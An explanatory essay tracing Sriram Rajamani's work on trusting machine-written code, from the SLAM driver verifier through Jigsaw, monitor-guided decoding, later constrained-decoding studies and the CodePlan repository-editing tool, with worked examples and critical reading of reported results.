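# Sriram Rajamani on whether AI-assisted programming can be trusted

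## Who Rajamani is and what it means to trust a program

Sriram Rajamani is a computer scientist and a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research. He works on AI-assisted programming, in which a language model writes some or all of a program. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text and code that writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Rajamani thinks something other than the model needs to check the code it produces. In a 2022 blog post, *Jigsaw fixes bugs in machine-written software*, Sharma, Parthasarathy, Rajamani and colleagues gave the reason, which is that the models can struggle to understand what a program does, so "the quality of the resulting code can't be guaranteed". Since June 2024, according to his Microsoft Research page, his job has been to combine language models with testing, static analysis and verification tools.

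The public record of Rajamani's views on this question consists of the 2022 post and the research paper behind it, a 2023 conversation for the podcast *AI Frontiers*, later papers with colleagues, and his research page. It appears to include no transcript or abstract of a lecture. Most of these sources are joint work, which is weaker evidence of what he thinks than an interview or an essay he signed alone. It is also easy to credit him with other people's work. Sumit Gulwani, another Microsoft researcher, gave the 2022 keynote *AI-assisted Programming*, and the Microsoft project *Trusted AI Assisted Programming* is Shuvendu Lahiri's.

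### What a check can establish

Long before language models, programmers had several ways of gaining confidence in code, and they differ a good deal in what they deliver. Take a function that should return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function has a bug. A colleague who reviews it may notice that `best` starts at zero and wonder what happens when every number is negative. A tired colleague may approve the function without noticing the bug. Review can catch any sort of mistake, including a misunderstanding of what the function is for, but it can't guarantee that the function is correct.

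Testing means running the function on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Each test here is an input-output example, which pairs one input with the output the program should give. The list 3, 9, 4 should give 9, and it does. A thousand lists of positive numbers would also pass. The list −5, −2 should give −2 but gives 0, and a programmer finds this error only by thinking to try such a list.

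Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. An analyser can show that this function never reads past the end of any list it is given, but it can't show that zero is a wrong answer, because the text doesn't record which answer the programmer wanted. If the programmer fixes the bug by starting `best` at the first number in the list, the analyser will warn that the function could crash on an empty list, which has no first number. That warning is a false alarm if the rest of the program never passes the function an empty list.

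In *Software Is More Than Code*, Rajamani (2007) wrote that testing finds errors that did happen, while static analysis finds errors that could happen. He described static analysis tools as a supplement to testing, not a replacement, and noted that they do not usually ensure that software does what its makers intended. He also distinguished heuristic analysers from sound ones. Heuristic analysers skip some paths through a program and approximate on others, so they miss bugs, but they can handle enormous amounts of code. Microsoft ran two of them, PREfix and PREfast, over all of Windows, and they accounted for more than 12% of the bugs the company fixed before shipping Windows Server 2003. A sound analyser covers every possible execution, but to do so it also covers some impossible ones, which cause its false alarms.

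Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a statement of what the program must do, precise enough to check the program against. The lecture slides *Verification and LLMs*, from a university course on AI-assisted software engineering, define a program verifier as a static analysis that proves such statements, and require it to be sound. Analysis and verification therefore differ in how much they prove.

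A verifier can prove that the original, faulty function meets a specification requiring only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. For −5 and −2, the function returns 0, which is at least as large as both. The verifier catches the mistake only if the specification also requires the result to be one of the numbers in the list. The first proof was correct, but its specification left out half of what "largest" means.

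### From hardware to device drivers

Rajamani came to verification from industry. He spent more than five years at Syntek and Xilinx, writing code for telecommunications and electronic circuit design, and saw badly built programs crash and let intruders in. He told John Roach, for the Microsoft profile *Sriram Rajamani squashed bugs on road to leadership role*, that he began to compare software with bridges, which do not fall down all the time. Civil engineers check a design with mathematical models before building it. He asked computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, about doing the same for programs, liked the answer, and left his job to do a doctorate there.

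Rajamani told the computing society ACM (2019) in an interview that his thesis was on hardware and used model checking, a technique that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. In 1999 he joined Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond and met Thomas Ball, who had spent six years at Bell Labs and knew compilers and program analysis. Windows then ran on more than 90% of the world's computers and had a reputation for crashing. Microsoft's data suggested that many of the crashes came from device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to a keyboard, a printer or a disk.

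Drivers suited the two men's skills. They run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so one faulty driver can bring down the whole machine. Many come from hardware makers outside Microsoft. They call Windows through an interface of more than 800 functions, with rules about which calls may follow which. They are also fairly small, usually under 100,000 lines. The two men called their tool SLAM. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004), a history of the project that Rajamani co-wrote, dates its start to two months of conversation at the end of 1999. A technical report with the main ideas followed in January 2000.

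### How SLAM works

One rule of the Windows interface concerns spinlocks, which stop two parts of the system from changing the same data at once. A driver must acquire and release a given lock in strict alternation. Here is a simplified version of the example that Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011) used in their retrospective, *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
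/* copy some data; x does not change */
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

A person can see that this is fine, because the driver acquires the lock and later releases it if `x` is above zero, and does neither otherwise. SLAM has to reach that conclusion mechanically, for every possible `x`.

Someone first writes the rule in a small language that resembles C. The rule is a machine with two states, Unlocked and Locked. Acquiring the lock moves the machine to Locked, and releasing it moves the machine back. Acquiring a lock that is already Locked, or releasing one that is Unlocked, leads to an error. SLAM inserts this machine into the driver so that every call to `acquire` or `release` also updates the state. The driver breaks the rule if and only if the combined program can reach the error.

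A real driver has far too many possible states to search one by one, so SLAM builds a simplified model, which Ball and Rajamani called a Boolean program. The model keeps all the driver's branches, loops and procedure calls but replaces its data with true-or-false variables, each standing for one fact about the driver. The first model has only one variable, which records whether the lock is held. It contains nothing about `x`, so it allows both outcomes at each `if`.

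SLAM then searches the model exhaustively and finds a violation. One path skips the `acquire` but still performs the `release`, so it releases a lock that isn't held.

Before reporting this as a bug, SLAM checks whether any input could make the real driver follow that path. The path requires `x > 0` to be false at the first `if` and true at the second, and no value of `x` satisfies both, so the alarm is false. SLAM extracts the condition `x > 0` from the proof that the path is impossible, adds it to the model as a second true-or-false variable, and searches again. The condition now has the same value at both `if`s, so no path leads to the error, and SLAM has proved that the driver obeys the rule.

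The proof is valid because the model can do everything the driver can do, and more, so if the model never reaches the error, neither does the driver. A violation in the model may be caused by what the model omits, which is why the extra check is needed. The loop may never end, because each refinement may produce another false alarm. The idea of refining a model in this way was older. Ball and Rajamani automated it for programs in an ordinary language, with pointers and procedure calls, at the same time as Edmund Clarke and colleagues automated it for hardware.

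### What it found in practice

For SLAM's first trial, Ball and Rajamani asked Bob Rinne, a manager in the Windows organisation, for a real, known bug that the tool could try to find. SLAM found it on 9 March 2001 in the floppy disk driver. On one path, the driver reported to Windows that a request was pending without having marked it as pending. By the end of that summer's work, the team had found seven previously unknown bugs.

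Turning the prototype into a product took years longer. The Static Driver Verifier combines SLAM with a library of ready-made rules, a model of the Windows kernel and scripts that let driver developers run it without knowing any logic. Ball, Levin and Rajamani reported that version 2.0, released with Windows 7 in 2009, found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, even though Microsoft applied it late in the development cycle, after all its other tools. Microsoft fixed all of those in its own drivers. For drivers on the older Windows Driver Model, 90% of the defects it reported were real, and it failed to reach an answer on 3.5% of checks. On the newer Windows Driver Framework, the figures were 98% and 0.04%. In a separate run, checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine.

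These are strong numbers for a verification tool, especially the low rate of false alarms. But they come from the people who built it, and they count defects rather than crashes avoided. The team had no reliable data on drivers from other companies, although Ball and colleagues had called those drivers the most important factor in the stability of Windows. The tool also could not handle programs of several hundred thousand lines, properties that depend on complicated data structures in memory, or code that runs several threads at once. Each proof also relies on hand-written stand-ins for the Windows functions that a driver calls. If a stand-in omits something the real function can do, the tool can miss a bug.

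### Rules instead of a full specification

SLAM did not need a description of what a driver is for, so a printer driver could satisfy every rule in the library and still print the wrong page. Ball and colleagues were explicit that they had settled for partial specifications. The founders of the field had hoped to prove programs fully correct, but in 2004 that goal remained "largely unrealized".

Partial rules were worth writing because so many drivers share them. Ball and colleagues named the source of specifications, and the effort of writing and maintaining them, as one of the hardest problems in formal methods. A rule about spinlocks applies to every driver that uses spinlocks, so a rule written once is useful for thousands of programs. Writing the rules was hard at first, and one senior manager remarked that it took a PhD to develop them. But verification experts wrote only 60 of the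 more than 210 rules in version 2.0. Software engineers and interns with no background in verification wrote or reworked the rest. When the designers of the newer driver framework could not express a rule naturally, they tried to redesign the interface so that they could.

This saves effort only for obligations that many programs share, which usually don't include a particular program's purpose.

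Rajamani took up that remaining problem in *Software Is More Than Code*, which he wrote after moving to Microsoft's new laboratory in India in late 2005. By then he regarded static analysis as a mature technique for detecting programming errors early. He wrote that the biggest problem in software engineering was still the gap between people's intent, as stated in requirements, and the detailed code that is supposed to carry it out. He compared looking for a high-level requirement in a million-line program to searching New York City for a lost cat with no map or street signs.

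He traced the problem to programmers' narrow idea of software. Most would say it consists of the code and the executable that ships to customers. He wanted it to include the requirements, the main design decisions and a fuller account of how the components interact, all in a form that tools could link to the code and keep up to date as it changed. In most companies, he wrote, this knowledge existed only in the heads of senior developers and architects. He also wanted this information to serve as a means of communication, because insurance experts, for example, know what insurance software should do but do not write the code.

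The essay is a short statement of direction and presents no tool or experiment. It also doesn't address the work of writing requirements and keeping them current, which is a real gap given Rajamani's own experience. Thousands of drivers share the spinlock rule, but the requirements for one insurance company's software may be useful only to that company. The essay does show that, fifteen years before he wrote about language models, Rajamani already held that tests need the support of program analysis and that the harder problem is connecting code with what people want from it.

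His interest in machine learning also came before the Jigsaw post. In India he built up a programming-languages group, whose early work included Yogi, a successor to SLAM's approach that combined checks made before a program runs with checks made during the run. In 2011 he and Ball received the Computer Aided Verification award for SLAM, and around 2016 he became the laboratory's director. By 2019 he was telling ACM that he wanted to build systems "both robust and flexible" by combining machine learning with program synthesis, which automatically constructs programs from a specification or examples. He had a modest application in mind, extracting structured information from web pages and machine-generated emails. His biography for the SPLASH (2020) programming conference listed the same combination as his current research, and in 2022 he and his colleagues applied it to code from large language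 models in Jigsaw.

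## 2022: checking and repairing generated code with examples

Jigsaw was a research tool that ran a language model's code on an example of what the user wanted and tried to repair the code if it failed. Rajamani co-wrote the paper about it with Naman Jain, Skanda Vaidyanath, Arun Iyer, Nagarajan Natarajan, Suresh Parthasarathy and Rahul Sharma. They tried it with two OpenAI models, the general-purpose GPT-3 and Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically on code. Codex was also part of GitHub Copilot, a code assistant, which is a tool that uses a language model to suggest or write code.

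In his November 2020 SPLASH keynote, *Models and Programs: Better Together*, Rajamani proposed turning learned models into programs that people could read and tools could verify. In Jigsaw, a model instead writes the program and a tool checks it.

### Why the output needs checking

Jain, Vaidyanath and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Jigsaw* that language models treat code as text and don't understand its syntax or its semantics (what the code does when it runs). A model can therefore produce a line that looks like correct code but does the wrong thing. They concluded that any system that uses such a model to generate code also needs program analysis.

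In practice, users had to check and repair generated code themselves. In their post of 31 March 2022, Sharma and colleagues described how a typical developer handles a fragment from Codex. She checks whether it compiles, and if it doesn't, she uses the error messages to fix it. Then she runs it on an input, and if the output is wrong, she repairs the code and tries again. The team wanted to automate this whole loop. They offered assurance only that the finished code would run and would give the intended output on the user's input.

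### How Jigsaw works

The team built Jigsaw for Pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Pandas has hundreds of functions, many with several optional settings, so even experienced programmers look up how to use them. The user types a request in English and supplies an input-output example consisting of a small table and the table it should become.

Jigsaw keeps a bank of questions with correct Pandas answers, drawn from documentation and tutorials, and adds the ones most similar to the user's request before sending it to the model. Without these examples, GPT-3 responded to a request to remove "Name:" from a column by calling `str.remove`, a function Pandas doesn't have. It correctly used `str.replace` when the examples were included.

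Jigsaw uses the user's input-output example only to check the code the model generates, and does not send it to the model. It also treats the model as a black box that takes in text and returns text. Most users could not retrain a model this large anyway, and the design lets them switch to a better one when it becomes available.

Jigsaw then runs each piece of code on the example input and compares the result with the example output. A crash counts as a failure. If any pieces pass, Jigsaw shows them to the user and stops; otherwise, it tries to repair the code.

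The simplest repair changes variable names. Programmers usually name their tables `df1` and `df2` in public code, so Codex tends to use those names even when the user's tables are `g1` and `g2`. It also mixes up the order, writing `df2.merge(df1)` instead of `df1.merge(df2)`. Jigsaw substitutes the available names until the code passes.

Another repair changes a function's arguments, the settings the code passes to it. Sharma and colleagues gave the example of a request to drop all the rows that are duplicated in column `inputB`.

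```
# from the model
dfout = dfin.drop_duplicates(subset=['inputB'])

# after repair
dfout = dfin.drop_duplicates(subset=['inputB'], keep=False)
```

Suppose the column holds 7, 7 and 9. The model's code returns the first 7 and the 9, because Pandas keeps the first of any duplicates by default, but the user wanted both 7s removed. Jigsaw keeps the function the model used and tries different arguments, taken from the request, the model's code, the column names and the variables in use. It stops when the output matches the user's table.

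The English allows either reading, though, so I would not call the model's version a misunderstanding of code. The example settles which one the user meant only if it happens to include a repeated value. If the column contains 7, 8 and 9, both versions return the same table and the model's code passes.

For other mistakes, Jigsaw edits the code's syntax tree, a representation that shows how the parts of an expression fit together. To select rows where `bar` is below 38 or above 60, the model wrote `dfin[dfin['bar']<38|dfin['bar']>60]`. This crashes because Python evaluates the `|` before the comparisons. The fix is to put parentheses around each comparison. Jigsaw learns such fixes from corrections that users make by hand. It groups similar corrections and derives a general rule from each group. More varied corrections produce better rules. Jigsaw learned a rule for inserting a missing "not"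 from fixes to different tasks, and that rule applied widely. A rule it learned from nearly identical fixes worked only on code with the same operators in the same order.

### What the team measured

Jain and colleagues used two sets of tasks, 68 from online forums such as StackOverflow and 21 from a hackathon with 25 users. The hackathon users saw each task as a picture of two tables and wrote the request in their own words, which produced 725 differently worded requests. The team counted an answer as correct if it passed the example and a person then confirmed that it matched the English request.

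| Model and tasks | Model alone | With variable names repaired | With all repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, forum tasks | 33.8% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-3, hackathon requests | 6.6% | 24.3% | 35.1% |
| Codex, forum tasks | 52.0% | 63.7% | 66.7% |
| Codex, hackathon requests | 31.2% | 67.5% | 72.2% |

All these figures were measured with Jigsaw adding similar questions and answers before each request. Each is an average of three runs at whichever of four randomness settings worked best. In their post, Sharma and colleagues gave rounded figures of about 30% for Codex alone, over 60% with Jigsaw, and over 80% after Jigsaw had learned from users. The 30% fits the results on the hackathon requests. Even without repairs, Codex did considerably better than that on the forum tasks.

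These results are for models from 2020 and 2021 on programs of about one line, so we can infer little from them about what later models can do. I find it more interesting that about 36 of the 41 points that the repairs added to Codex on the hackathon requests came from swapping variable names. Jain and colleagues attributed these errors partly to the models' habit of using common names and partly to users who didn't say which tables they meant. In the second case, the model lacked information that Jigsaw had. Fixing these errors is useful, but they are weak evidence for the claim that models fail because they don't understand semantics.

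The figure of over 80% comes from the second session of the hackathon. After the first session, the team added 128 new question-and-answer pairs to Jigsaw's bank and updated its repair rules. On the second session's requests, the updated version beat the original by over 30 points with GPT-3 and about 15 with Codex. The share of tasks that users solved also rose, from 71% in the first session to 82% in the second.

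But the tasks in the second session closely resembled those in the first. Three were identical, nine differed only in their constants and nine had different arguments. The team did not add new pairs for the identical tasks, and it designed the sessions this way to imitate a large group of programmers working on one project. The result is encouraging for such a group, but it doesn't show that Jigsaw would improve as much for users whose tasks have less in common. Jain and colleagues also acknowledged that 25 people were too few to establish a gain in productivity.

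### What passing an example proves

Sharma and colleagues illustrated Jigsaw with a table whose `country` column reads "Name: India", "Name: USA" and "UK". The user wants "India", "USA" and "UK". The code printed in the post calls the column `c`, so it would crash on the table shown beside it, which is exactly the sort of slip that running an example catches. With the right column name, it is the first of these two programs:

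```
df['country'] = df['country'].str.replace('Name: ', '')

df['country'] = df['country'].str.split(': ').str[-1]
```

The second program splits the text wherever a colon and a space occur and keeps the last piece. Both programs turn the three entries into "India", "USA" and "UK", so both pass. But if another row reads "Name: Congo: Kinshasa", the first program returns "Congo: Kinshasa" and the second returns only "Kinshasa". Jigsaw's assurance holds for both programs, even though the second silently loses data.

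The first program can also fail. The user asked to remove a prefix, but `replace` removes "Name: " anywhere in the text, so "Official Name: India" would become "Official India". Further examples would expose both problems if the user thought to write them. No finite set of examples would rule out every wrong program, since a program could store the answers to those examples and fail on everything else. Passing the examples is evidence that the code is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on which examples the user chose.

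The search for repairs weakens this evidence further. A model writing one program that passes is fairly reassuring, but if Jigsaw tries hundreds of variations and reports the first that passes, the match is more likely to be an accident.

Jain and colleagues knew about this problem, and their comparison with an older tool, AutoPandas, shows how serious it can be. AutoPandas writes Pandas code from input-output examples alone, without an English request. It could handle only 27 of the team's 89 tasks. For 16 of those 27, the example did not fully specify the intended program, and on many of them AutoPandas returned code that fitted the example but wasn't what was intended. It solved 16 of the 27, against 20 for Codex alone and 23 for Jigsaw. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because AutoPandas had less information and the team stopped it after three minutes. Still, I think it supports their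 decision to use both kinds of input. The English request makes the model more likely to write sensible programs, and the example then eliminates some of the wrong ones.

The remaining cases are programs that look sensible and pass the examples but are wrong. In the experiments, a person read the code and rejected these. Jigsaw automates part of the vetting, but an ordinary user would have to make this judgement herself. The accuracy figures also don't separate failures she would notice from those she might miss. She knows there is a problem when Jigsaw finds no program that passes, but if it gives her a wrong program that does, she may not find out until she runs it on a row it handles incorrectly.

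### The prediction, and the questions left open

Sharma and colleagues expected models to improve but believed that Jigsaw "will still be required for providing the guardrails". Jain and colleagues reasoned that models inherently don't understand the code they generate, so a gap will remain between what they produce and what users expect, and that tools that do analyse the code can close it better.

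The paper's own numbers give this mixed support. Codex was the stronger model, and the repairs as a whole helped it at least as much as they helped GPT-3. But the repairs to arguments and syntax trees, which come closest to fixing semantics, added 5.4 and 10.8 points for GPT-3 on the two sets of tasks and only 3.0 and 4.7 for Codex. Two models are too few to show a trend, but the smaller gains for Codex are what one would expect if better models made fewer of the mistakes Jigsaw was built to repair.

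The word "inherently" is also hard to reconcile with the post's first open question, whether training could teach models the semantics of code. If it could, the stated reason for the prediction would be wrong, but I think there would still be a case for checking. Human programmers understand what code means and still write tests, because they make mistakes and misread what other people want. The check, unlike the repairs, also doesn't depend on the particular errors that GPT-3 and Codex made.

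Sharma and colleagues also asked whether examples would work outside Pandas, and what to do when no example is available. A small trial with TensorFlow, a machine learning library, was promising. Codex alone solved 8 of 25 tasks, and repairing variable names raised this to 15. The team estimated by hand that the other repairs could bring it to 19. But TensorFlow, like Pandas, mostly turns one block of data into another, which makes examples easy to write. It is much harder to give a single input and output for a program that runs a website. The team didn't know how burdensome writing examples would be even for Pandas users, and said this needed study.

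Jain and colleagues wanted generated code to be fast and secure and to respect licences, as well as to produce correct output. They suggested adding static analysis to the check and using richer specifications, including conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs and limits on its time and memory use. Rajamani had worked with rules of this general kind in SLAM.

Shah interviewed Rajamani, apparently in May 2022, for a series produced in partnership with Microsoft India. Rajamani said in *Model Behaviour* that AI was disrupting programming itself, "like a snake biting its own tail". He wondered whether AI agents would be writing all our code in five years, but didn't offer an answer or say how anyone would check that much code.

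Microsoft has since ended the *Jigsaw* project, according to its archived page. The project's last stated focus, according to the page for *AI meets PL*, a wider Microsoft research programme, was learning to fix security vulnerabilities in JavaScript. Input-output examples are a poor guide to fixing such vulnerabilities, because a vulnerable program can give the right answer on every input an ordinary user would try and fail only on one that an attacker has constructed.

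## 2023 to mid-2024: static analysis during generation and across whole projects

Rajamani had been building programming tools that combined machine learning with program analysis, but by 2023 general-purpose language models had overtaken some of this work. He told Ashley Llorens on the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers* that his custom models "were no longer relevant". He and his colleagues moved on to problems they would not have dared to attempt two years earlier.

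Code assistants such as Copilot made suggestions for the file a programmer had open. Rajamani wanted to make changes across an entire repository, meaning all the files in a software project. He imagined asking a tool to replace one package with another throughout the Xbox or Windows code. He argued that this required program analysis as well as a model, because no model could take in 100 million lines at once.

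This differs from the argument he and his colleagues made for Jigsaw, that models don't understand what code does. Even a model with perfect understanding would struggle if it couldn't see most of the project. But the new argument supports program analysis less directly, because a plain text search would also find much of the code the model needs.

Rajamani's other interviews from this period add little on the question. Microsoft Research's *News & features* page lists an undated interview with the Indian Express about extreme classification, which sorts items into millions of categories. Forbes India published a video interview, *Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research on AI and deep tech in India*, on 28 June 2024. Its description mentions local uses of AI, how modern models work and lessons from the lab, but not checking generated code.

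### "Better together"

On the podcast, Rajamani used the phrase "better together" to describe a division of labour in causal reasoning. His colleague Amit Sharma and others had spent years building DoWhy, a tool that estimates causes and effects from data. Users must first give DoWhy some assumptions, such as that hot weather affects ice cream sales. The team was stunned to find that language models could do some of DoWhy's work on their own, and wondered whether anyone still needed specialised research on causal reasoning.

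They concluded that the two were complementary. Much causal knowledge is written down somewhere, so GPT-4 could supply the assumptions that only people had supplied before. DoWhy could then test them statistically against the data.

Rajamani said that the rest of the lab was going through something similar, and programming was one of his examples. By analogy, a model could propose code and an analyser could test it. One important difference is that DoWhy has data about the world to test an assumption against, while a program checker needs a specification, which someone usually has to write. For some simple rules, though, such as calling only functions that exist, the checker can get the information it needs from the project itself.

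### Ruling out names that don't exist

In *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (2023), Lakshya Agrawal, Navin Goyal, Aditya Kanade, Shuvendu Lahiri and Rajamani used this information while the model was still writing. Their method, monitor-guided decoding, prevents one kind of mistake, whereas Jigsaw tried to repair finished code.

In their main example, a Java program creates an object that describes a server and must then set its address. The right methods are `withIp` and `withPort`, which are defined in another file that the models hadn't seen. Two models wrote `host` and `port` instead, which are sensible names but don't exist in this project, so the code would not compile.

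Programmers avoid this mistake because their editors help them. When a programmer types an object's name and a dot, the editor runs a static analysis and lists the names that can follow. The monitor does the same for the model. When the generated code ends in a dot after an object, the monitor uses the analysis to find the object's type and every method and field available on that type. The analysis can cover the whole repository and its libraries, so none of that has to fit in the model's input.

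The monitor then compares the list with the tokens the model could write next. Any token that can't begin or complete a listed name gets probability zero. If *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, and *m*(*t*) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t)·m(t) / Σᵤ p(u)·m(u)

The sum runs over all tokens *u*, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

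Suppose a model has just written `order.`, the next method should return the amount a customer owes, and each method name is a single token. The model gives probability 0.5 to `getTotal`, which doesn't exist, 0.3 to `amountDue`, which is right, and 0.2 to `subtotal`, which exists but leaves out tax. The mask removes `getTotal`, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.6 for `amountDue` and 0.4 for `subtotal`.

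The mask doubles the chance of the right answer, but it also doubles the chance of a wrong answer that compiles. The compiler would have caught the most likely mistake without the mask, but it can't detect any of the mistakes that remain. This isn't a reason to avoid masking, since a programmer who rejected `getTotal` and asked the model to try again until it chose a real name would get the same 0.6 and 0.4. But code that compiles because of a mask is weaker evidence of a good model than code that compiles without one.

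Real names often take several tokens. After the model writes `with`, the monitor drops every name that doesn't start that way and allows only `Ip`, `Port` and any other valid endings. It stops intervening when the name is complete. Masking one token at a time can produce the wrong name. If the model starts to write `getTotal` and the only real name beginning with `get` is `getCustomer`, the mask allows `get` and then forces `Customer`, which the model may have given a very low probability.

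### More code compiled, but was it right?

Agrawal and colleagues collected 100 Java repositories published after 31 March 2022, so that the models would not have seen them in training. They took 1,420 methods from these repositories and made 10,538 prompts, each ending at a dot partway through a method. The model had to write the rest of the method. The team then put the result back into the repository and checked whether the whole project compiled. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of six attempts compiled.

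| Model | Parameters | Unguided | Guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| CodeGen | 2 billion | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| CodeGen | 6 billion | 58.6% | 72.3% |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 62.7% | 74.3% |

Guidance raised every model's score by 11 to 14 points. With guidance, the smallest model beat an unguided text-davinci-003, which was 500 times larger. This made running small models on a programmer's own machine look more practical.

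The gains were much smaller when the team compared the output with the original programmers' code. On a measure of how far into the method the two versions stayed identical, guidance raised SantaCoder's score from 32.1% to 34.3%, while text-davinci-003 scored 38.8% unguided. A low score doesn't prove that the code was wrong, since a programmer can write a correct method in many ways, and none of the team's measures tested what the methods did. Even so, text-davinci-003's higher score suggests that it was still better at choosing what to write.

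Showing the model more of the surrounding code also helped, and combining this with the monitor helped more. SantaCoder's code compiled 68.2% of the time when the prompt included the code after the gap as well as before it, and 80.2% when the monitor was also used. About a fifth of prompts still produced no version that compiled, partly because this monitor checked only names after a dot.

The team also built monitors for other rules, including some about the order of calls. Android's media player, for example, doesn't allow a program to stop it when it has already stopped. SantaCoder wrote `stop()` in that situation, but with a monitor it wrote `reset()`, the only legal call. This is the same kind of rule as SLAM's rule about locks, but the monitor applies it while the code is being written. The team tried these other monitors on only ten small examples, so the results show that the idea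 can work but give little evidence of how often it would.

The monitor increased average generation time by 83% in 161 cases where the 6-billion-parameter model wrote the same number of tokens with and without it, though the team hadn't tried to optimise the monitor. Its analysis could also be wrong, because editors use heuristics to analyse unfinished code, and these can suggest a wrong name or omit a right one. Agrawal and colleagues wrote that guaranteeing correctness would still take testing and human inspection.

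### Later work on guiding models

In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) found that the monitor can miss errors when a single token contains the end of a name and several characters after it. If `size` is a valid name, the monitor accepts any token that starts with `size(`, even if the rest of the token contains an error. Their method keeps only the valid part of such a token and makes the model continue from there.

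They also wanted a stronger guarantee for scripts generated for a video game, because no programmer would fix mistakes before players saw them. They designed a simplified version of the language Lua in which every variable has a declared type. By restricting the language further and choosing the game's functions carefully, they could guarantee that scripts would finish without crashing, though the quality of the game still depended on the model.

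Better models may still invent names. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash for code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. Every time, it wrote `T.Buffer` instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`, carrying over a name from a closely related language that it handled well. Zhang and colleagues regarded models as fluent in mainstream languages and concentrated on less common ones. Masks may now be more useful there than for ordinary Java.

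Their system updates the list of valid names as the program declares new ones, so the model can't refer to anything undefined. With it, the share of database queries that returned the right results rose from 76% to 100%. It generated tokens about 17% more slowly than an unconstrained model. Agrawal and colleagues had measured an 83% increase in time, which is equivalent to about 45% fewer tokens per second, so the slowdown seems to have shrunk a good deal, although the models and languages were different. Zhang and colleagues claimed only a "slice of correctness", since the model still determines which algorithm to use and what data to query.

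Security is harder to handle with a mask than names are, because a name either exists or doesn't, while whether a line is dangerous often depends on what the program is for. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the model a static analyser's warnings as advice. Their system runs the analyser after each line and, if it raises a warning, deletes the line, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model try again.

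In the best case, this raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, and used 1.7 times as many tokens. A slower method that repeatedly repaired finished programs reached 66.2% with 9.8 times as many. A model that criticised and revised its own work, with no analyser, reached 63.5% with 18.3 times as many. That last result is some evidence against the view that something other than the model has to do the checking. On these tasks, the analyser's main advantage over self-criticism was that it used far fewer tokens.

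These tasks also favoured the analyser, because they had been selected from those on which analysers raise warnings. On another benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the model had almost no advice to follow.

On a third, the advice was often harmful. The tasks required a web server to accept connections from outside its own machine, which one of the analyser's rules flags as a risk. In 79 of 83 cases the models followed the warning and made the server unreachable, despite instructions in the prompt to put the task first. Because an unreachable server is hard to attack, a careless evaluation could have counted this as a security improvement.

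Lunghi and colleagues found a similar problem with using the analyser as the judge. In all 12 comparisons on the favourable benchmark, guidance significantly increased the number of working programs that raised no warnings, but a separate security assessment confirmed a significant gain in only two.

### Editing a whole project

CodePlan was an attempt at the larger problem Rajamani described on the podcast. He developed it with Ramakrishna Bairi, Atharv Sonwane, Aditya Kanade, Vageesh D C, Arun Iyer, Suresh Parthasarathy, B. Ashok and Shashank Shet. CodePlan uses static analysis to work out where the model should make the next change, rather than to restrict what the model writes.

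*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a library for complex numbers. The old version of the library returns a pair of numbers, and the new version returns an object with fields called `real` and `imag`. The model correctly updates `func`, a function that calls the library, but `func` now returns an object too. The project no longer builds because `process`, a function in another file, still expects a pair.

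CodePlan first builds a dependency graph, a map of which parts of the code call, use or inherit from which others. It gives the model the first piece of code to edit, then compares the old and new versions to classify the change. If a function's inputs or output type changed, CodePlan adds all its callers to the list of places to visit. If only the function's body changed, it adds the callers only when the edit affects an object they can also reach. If a class gained a new field, it adds the code that sets up objects of that class.

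At each place, CodePlan gives the model the relevant code, the earlier edits that led there and an explanation of how they are connected. The model can leave the code as it is if no change is needed. Every edit updates the graph and may add more places to the list. When the list is empty, CodePlan builds the project or runs another check, and any errors become the starting points for a new round.

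A simpler approach is to make the first edit, try to build the project and ask the model to fix each error. Bairi and colleagues compared CodePlan with this approach, giving the model the same kind of background information. The simpler approach can fail because an error message may point to the wrong place, so that the easiest way to remove the error is to undo the intended edit. It also misses the many necessary changes whose omission causes no error. In one Python project, the first edit made a function look for an extra entry, `api_endpoint`, in the data that its callers passed to it. The type checker reported no error. CodePlan detected that the callers shared this data and found all ten other places that the original developers had changed.

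The team tested CodePlan with GPT-4 on six repositories. Three were C# projects that needed to move to a new logging or testing framework, and three were Python projects that needed smaller changes. CodePlan got five of the six into a valid state, while the simpler approach got none. In the largest migration, which involved 97 files, CodePlan found all 438 blocks of code that needed editing. It left six build errors after its first round and fixed them in its second. The simpler approach missed 101 blocks and ended with 68 errors.

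The results depended on the information given to the model as well as on the plan. When the team removed the earlier edits and related code from the prompts for one project, CodePlan missed 39 of 151 blocks and left 34 build errors. Two more rounds of repairs raised the number of errors to 69. An external check could report the errors, but the model lacked the information to fix them.

These are good results for 2023, but six repositories is a small sample. The largest had about 20,000 lines, and Rajamani had talked about 100 million, roughly 5,000 times as many. The team could also compare CodePlan's edits with those the developers had already made, but a company starting a new migration would have no finished version to compare with. It would need tests to catch changes that build successfully but behave wrongly.

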